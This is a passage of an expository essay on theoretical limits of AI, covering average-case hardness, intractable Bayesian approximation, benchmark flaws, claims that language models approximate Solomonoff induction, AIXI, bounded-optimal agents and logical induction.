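A problem is hard on average if every fast method fails on a substantial share of inputs from a stated distribution. Cryptography requires problems that are hard in this sense. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would also have to be about a particular distribution, that of human behaviour, which nobody can yet define mathematically.

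Guerzhoy also argues from our own existence. Suppose that no physical process could produce creatures with human language in a feasible amount of time unless P equals NP. Since such creatures exist, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe. A sceptic could accept the second, but most people would probably rather reject the initial assumption.

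### When approximation is hard too

When a problem is intractable to solve exactly, approximating the solution can be intractable too. Some psychologists model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. Exact updating is intractable in general, and *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) cites proofs that approximate updating is too.

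We can see why by hiding a switch puzzle in a question about probabilities. Take a 3-SAT puzzle with n switches and set each one by tossing a fair coin. Toss one more coin, X. A bell rings in two cases:

- X is heads and the switches satisfy all the rules.
- X is tails and all the switches are on.

We hear the bell and want to know the probability that X was heads. If s settings satisfy the rules, it is s/(s + 1), because the bell rings in s + 1 equally likely outcomes and X is heads in s of them. The probability is zero if the puzzle has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. An estimate within 0.2 of the true value is enough to distinguish these cases, so any method that always produced one would solve an NP-hard problem.

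Simulation doesn't help. With 100 switches and no solution, the bell rings about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ trials, so we would almost never get a case to learn from.

Hard cases like this one needn't be typical. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for restrictions on the inputs that make the calculation feasible, then checking whether the problems people actually face meet them. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly advise changing an intractable theory of the mind as little as possible to make it tractable. Their advice seems to apply to their own model of learning too. The next step would be to restrict D to something closer to human behaviour and see whether the problem is still hard.

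### What AI systems can do in 2026

No test result could refute the theorem, because it concerns all distributions and ever larger situations, while any test covers a finite sample from one distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, but this claim is much harder to defend. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 letters and spaces. Even if a trillion of them were acceptable answers to a question, a random string would be acceptable only about twice in 10¹⁷ attempts. A chatbot that answered just 1% of ordinary questions acceptably would therefore beat chance by an enormous factor.

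They also say that AI systems will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations". That may be true, but the formal standard weights situations by how often they occur, so a system can easily meet the standard while failing in exponentially many situations that almost never come up.

High test scores are weaker evidence than they look, though. Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions raise scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct programs. On SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder and partly private, leading models solved about 23% when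 it came out in 2025.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't prove that machines lack the ability, but they predict that tests with constantly renewed problems will show that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training data. Some recent results in mathematics count against this prediction. The Gemini-based system that proved new rules for 11 six-state Turing machines couldn't have memorised them, since nobody had found them before. The same is true of the October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's model, if independent reviewers confirm it. Both results come from a field where a program can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence of how machines would handle a conversation or a household.

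The Turing machine results are also a good example of progress on a problem that no program can solve in general. If modern cryptography is secure, no feasible AI can break it, however well it was trained, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people. But people can't break secure cryptography either, so this limit doesn't separate them from machines.

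## Are language models approximations of the uncomputable ideal?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Solomonoff's method also predicts what comes next in a string of data, and some researchers describe language models as approximations of it. This description has some merit for certain small networks that researchers trained to approximate the method, but for models trained on human text, the arguments so far establish little more than a resemblance.

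### Logarithmic loss

Training adjusts a language model to make its logarithmic loss small. If the model gives probability p to the symbol that actually comes next, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. The losses on a text x add up to −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. A compression program that used the model's predictions could shrink the text to roughly this many bits.

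Solomonoff's predictor has a strong guarantee for the same loss, because it is a weighted mixture of other predictors. Sterkenburg derives the guarantee in one line. If a mixture ξ gives weight w to a predictor μ, then ξ(x) is at least w · μ(x), and so

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

If w is 2^(−1000), for example, the mixture's total loss exceeds μ's by at most 1,000 bits on any text, however long. For a book of a million words, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per word.

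A network can also learn to imitate a mixture without anyone programming it to. Suppose we train one on many short sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence comes from a coin chosen at random from two, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. After a single head, the first coin is four times as likely as the second, so the best estimate of the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Any other answer has a higher average loss, so successful training pushes the network towards 0.68. If we replace the coins with random programs for a universal machine, the prediction with the lowest average loss is Solomonoff's.

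### Three meanings of "approximation"

The statement that a computable predictor approximates the ideal can mean at least three things:

- Convergence: as its computing power grows, its predictions come as close to the ideal ones as we like.
- Bounded error: its average loss on data from a stated source exceeds the ideal's by at most a stated amount.
- Resemblance: like the ideal, it favours simple explanations.

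Resemblance is by far the easiest to achieve. An ordinary file compressor also favours short descriptions, but it finds no pattern in the digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate the ideal. They ran random programs of limited length and running time on a universal machine, and trained the networks to predict the output. They tested five kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, in three sizes each, all far smaller than commercial language models.

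They also trained networks on data from random context trees, the class of models that Veness and colleagues had used in their version of AIXI. The ideal mixture is computable for this class, so they could compare the networks with it. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on sequences of 256 bits. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers did not.

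Larger networks made smaller errors on the random programs, and the networks beat a rough benchmark based on the programs' lengths. But nobody can calculate what Solomonoff's predictor would have scored, so the experiment can't show how close the networks came to it. Transformers trained on data from the random programs did slightly better on some unrelated pattern problems.

The context-tree results are good evidence of bounded error for that class of data and that sequence length. The case for convergence to Solomonoff's predictor is theoretical, and it requires that the limits on the programs grow forever, that the network be large enough at every stage, and that training find the best possible settings. A language model doesn't meet the first requirement, because it is trained on human text, not the output of random programs. The predictor with the lowest loss on human text assigns that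 text its true probabilities, which may be very different from Solomonoff's.

### A proof for language models?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. They use a trained model to compress a text x, then build a program that contains the compressed text, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed. The program restores x and uses the model to continue it. Each seed gives a different program whose output begins with x, and Wan and Mei call the total weight of these programs M̄(x).

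These are only some of the programs that print x, so M̄(x) is at most the Solomonoff prior M(x). Lowering the loss shortens the compressed text, which raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates the prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff's.

Their program also needs the model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes 1.6 × 10¹³ bits to write down, and including them in the program would give every such program a tiny weight. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained model into the reference machine, but this puts everything the model learned into the reference machine and so changes M(x).

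Sterkenburg points out that for any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make that predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. For example, Laplace's rule of succession never learns the sequence 010101…, but we could still build it into the reference machine, compress texts with it and repeat Wan and Mei's construction.

Lower bounds on values of the prior M also don't bound its predictions, because each prediction is a ratio of two such values. Suppose M(x) is 0.5 and M(x1) is 0.4, so the probability that 1 comes after x is 0.8. If the lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.1, their ratio is 0.25.

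Wan and Mei's own formula also implies that M̄ moves away from M as the text grows. For long texts, M̄ gives each possible next symbol about a quarter of the probability that the model gives it. They note that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this factor. Without rescaling, M̄(x) falls to about 4^(−t) times the model's probability for a text x of t symbols, while M(x) always stays above some fixed fraction of the model's probability. The proof therefore shows only that a language model's predictions agree with those of a prior built from the same model.

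They also report an experiment on sorting texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary messages. Language models did better when the worked examples in the prompt were ones they had been unsure about, and smaller models gained most. This result is useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because choosing the examples a model finds hardest is a natural strategy even without Solomonoff's ideas.

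Better evidence for a resemblance comes from a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, which Sterkenburg discusses. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit. When they set a network's parameters at random, it computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. However, they measured complexity with Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, because the length of the shortest program is uncomputable. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in treating the networks' preference for simple functions as a stand-in for a universal one. A designer would still need to know for which kinds of data that preference works well.

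### What a small average error guarantees

Suppose somebody did train a network whose average loss, on data from a universal mixture, was only slightly above the ideal. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the ideal's guarantee would survive. Let η be the network's excess loss in bits, averaged over whole sequences, and let K be the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the data. They add up the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities. For the ideal, the total is at most of order K. For the network, it is at most of order

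K + η · 2^K.

The second term is large because the average barely reflects failures on rare processes. A process with a weight of one in a million adds only a millionth of its loss to the average. If η is 0.01, the network can waste 10,000 bits on that process alone and stay within the limit.

With η = 0.01, the extra term is about 10 for K = 10, about 10,000 for K = 20 and about 10¹³ for K = 50. Each prediction adds at most 2 to the total, so the bound for K = 50 guarantees nothing until the data contain trillions of symbols. Fifty bits is about six characters of text, so almost every process of practical interest is more complex than that. Li and Teng show that the error can reach this order for infinitely many computable processes.

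These are worst cases. On average over the whole mixture, the network's squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most about 0.7η. So a network with a small η is a good approximation in the sense of bounded error, but it lacks the ideal's separate guarantee for each computable process.

### When the predictor guides an agent

An agent that plans with a learned predictor also chooses the situations in which it has to predict. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. It assumes a fixed number of cycles, finitely many actions and percepts, and an excess loss of at most η on the training data. Those data come from one way of acting, and the agent may later act differently.

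A new number, κ, measures the difference as the largest factor by which any history is more common when the agent acts than it was in training. If the agent always takes an action that appears in one training episode out of a thousand, κ is at least 1,000. The extra error can then reach the order of κ · η · 2^K, so the effects of rare actions and rare worlds can multiply. But κ and 2^K multiply fully only if the agent's history identifies its world before the prediction is made. If all the worlds look alike until then, the factor 2^K drops out and κ remains.

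One of Suwandi's examples shows how perfect prediction in training can lead to a bad choice. A safe action earns 0.5 on average and a risky one earns 0.9, but the training data contain only the safe action. A predictor can match the data perfectly and still predict 0.1 for the risky action. The agent then always chooses the safe action and earns 0.4 less on average than it would from the risky one.

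In another example, the predictor is wrong about only one sequence of actions. It predicts a reward of 0.75 for that sequence, but the true reward is 0.25. Every other sequence earns 0.5. With two possible actions and twenty cycles, random behaviour produces the bad sequence about once in a million episodes, so the error barely affects the training loss. But a planner chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward, which is this one.

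Suwandi also proves a more reassuring result. Scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, and call a situation poorly covered if the agent meets it more than c times as often as the training data did. If δ is the probability of entering such a situation during an episode, the plan's value according to the network differs from its value according to the ideal mixture by at most

δ + √(0.35 · c · η).

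For δ = 0.02, c = 10 and η = 0.001, this is about 0.08. A designer could use the formula to decide whether to collect more data on neglected actions or improve the predictor on the existing data.

However, no one has shown that any deployed language model meets the assumption behind these results. Suwandi notes that a low loss on ordinary text doesn't establish it, because the assumption concerns data from the mixture. Limited memory can also prevent η from falling below a certain level. For example, if the first bit is random and the second repeats it, a predictor that no longer stores the first bit incurs an average loss of one bit on the second, and further training can't reduce this.

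Suwandi's appendix rules out a permanent version of the guarantee. For any fixed computable predictor, a version of Putnam's argument produces a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong. If the mixture gives this sequence weight w, the predictor's average excess loss after H symbols is at least

0.678 · w · H − 1 bits.

So no single computable predictor keeps η bounded for data of every length. The result doesn't exclude a different predictor for each length, or a good predictor for a smaller class of worlds. It also has no practical consequence when w is tiny. If w is 2^(−1000), the formula stays below zero until H exceeds 10³⁰⁰. The theorem shows that no fixed language model has the ideal's guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect such a model to fail on any text that people will write.

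### AIXI as the endpoint of a scale

Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter and Legg, go further. They describe machine intelligence as a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence to the ideal, AIXI, which they call universal AI. A system's position depends on its score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

They grant that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, but add that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for linear gains in intelligence. AIXItl, for example, needs twice as much for each extra bit of program length.

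Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on internet text is a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. Adding explicit planning to the predictor would bring it closer to AIXI. They think this gives some support to the idea that current methods can be taken a long way, though they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also note that today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and that the theory of AIXI hasn't been the main driver of modern AI.

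AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method together. A trained model has processed trillions of words, so it should be compared with an AIXI that has been given the same text. A specialised method may still do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tests.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers its idealised agents as a theoretical model of agents built on language models, because both predict their own actions as well as their observations. This structural similarity doesn't carry the ideal's guarantees over to the real systems. Wyeth and Hutter have shown that a universal predictor of whole histories, including actions, does not necessarily predict the effects of actions as well as AIXI's mixture does.

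### Is the ideal any use to a designer?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg doubts that it plays this role in AI research, or that it should.

The description of AI research as approaching the ideal predictor is too easy to satisfy. If every computable predictor is an approximation relative to some reference machine, the field would fit that description whatever its methods were. The description also doesn't help researchers choose which of the infinitely many versions of the predictor to approach, or work out which approximations are better in the near term. For example, a program that tries all 30-bit programs for a billion steps each and a transformer trained on English text are both finite, but we can't tell from the theory of the ideal which will predict English better.

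Sterkenburg also questions what the preference for simplicity contributes, since a mixture with any other positive weights would learn every computable pattern too. No computable approximation can learn them all. He argues that this leaves hardly more than the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks designers would do better to ask which assumptions a method makes and which data those assumptions suit.

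Solomonoff viewed the same mathematics more favourably. In *Algorithmic Probability: Theory and Applications* (2009), he called a prediction method complete if it eventually finds any regularity that a program can describe. No complete method is computable, but he accepted this limitation in exchange for completeness and didn't think it prevented people from using approximations.

He was right that no computable method can be complete. But as Sterkenburg points out, a computable approximation isn't complete either, so it lacks the property that was supposed to justify accepting uncomputability. The ideal is still useful for proofs. Li and Teng's bounds, for instance, show which errors can occur despite a low average loss, and they require a precise ideal to measure those errors against. A designer choosing between two programs for an actual computer needs a different kind of theory.

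### Ideals that include the cost of computing

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Instead of asking for the best action, they ask for the best program on a given machine:

l* = arg max V(l, R, E), over all programs l that can run on machine R.

V is the expected value of the outcome when machine R runs program l in the environments E. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher V. Time spent computing affects V because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

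One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters arriving on a conveyor belt, one per second. A fast program reads an address in half a second and gets 90% right, while a careful one takes two seconds and gets 99% right. The careful program can handle only every other letter, so it sorts at most 49.5% correctly, and the fast one is better. On a computer twice as fast, the careful program keeps up and sorts 99% correctly. AIXI's definition ranks only actions, so a designer can't use it to decide when to switch programs.

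A finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one exists, but finding it may be infeasible. A kilobyte of memory already allows about 2^8000 programs, and the definition of the best one does not account for the computation needed to search them. The designer also has to specify the environments and what counts as success.

Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a computer faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original computer for all sufficiently hard problems. This standard makes unknown deadlines manageable. If a program makes attempts that take 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, then whenever the deadline comes, the last finished attempt had more than a quarter of the total time, so a computer four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

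In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a small part of the computation that runs its environment, so it is always smaller than the environment, however much it grows. They propose a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex but that the agent can still predict from experience. An agent that stops learning is never optimal under this goal, whereas AIXI's theory has no notion of limited capacity. The exact measure of interactivity is uncomputable because it relies on shortest programs, so their experiments use prediction errors instead. In these tests, standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

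Logical induction addresses a different gap in AIXI, which is how to reason about a calculation that hasn't finished. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016. Every day, their algorithm gives each mathematical statement a probability, which it treats as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must be set so that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

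Suppose the contracts concern digits of π too remote to calculate in time, and each pays $1 if a certain digit is 7. If the price stayed at 30 cents and 7 came up about a tenth of the time, as it appears to, the simple strategy of selling every contract would gain an average of about 20 cents on each. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents. The algorithm simulates more and more strategies and searches for prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing.

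The prices on any day are computable. In the limit, a statement's price is one dollar if and only if the statement is provable. No program can compute these limiting prices, because such a program could decide which statements are provable, which Turing and Alonzo Church proved impossible in 1936. Putnam's construction doesn't defeat the standard, because calculating a sequence designed to make the algorithm predict badly requires running the algorithm, which takes far too long for any strategy that has to trade in polynomial time.

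The most relevant result for a designer is that when programs run forever, the algorithm learns to give a low probability to their stopping within any given computable time limit, even if nobody can prove that they never stop. AIXI's definition, by contrast, assumes that it is already known which programs stop. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so it may assign absurd probabilities for any finite number of steps before then.
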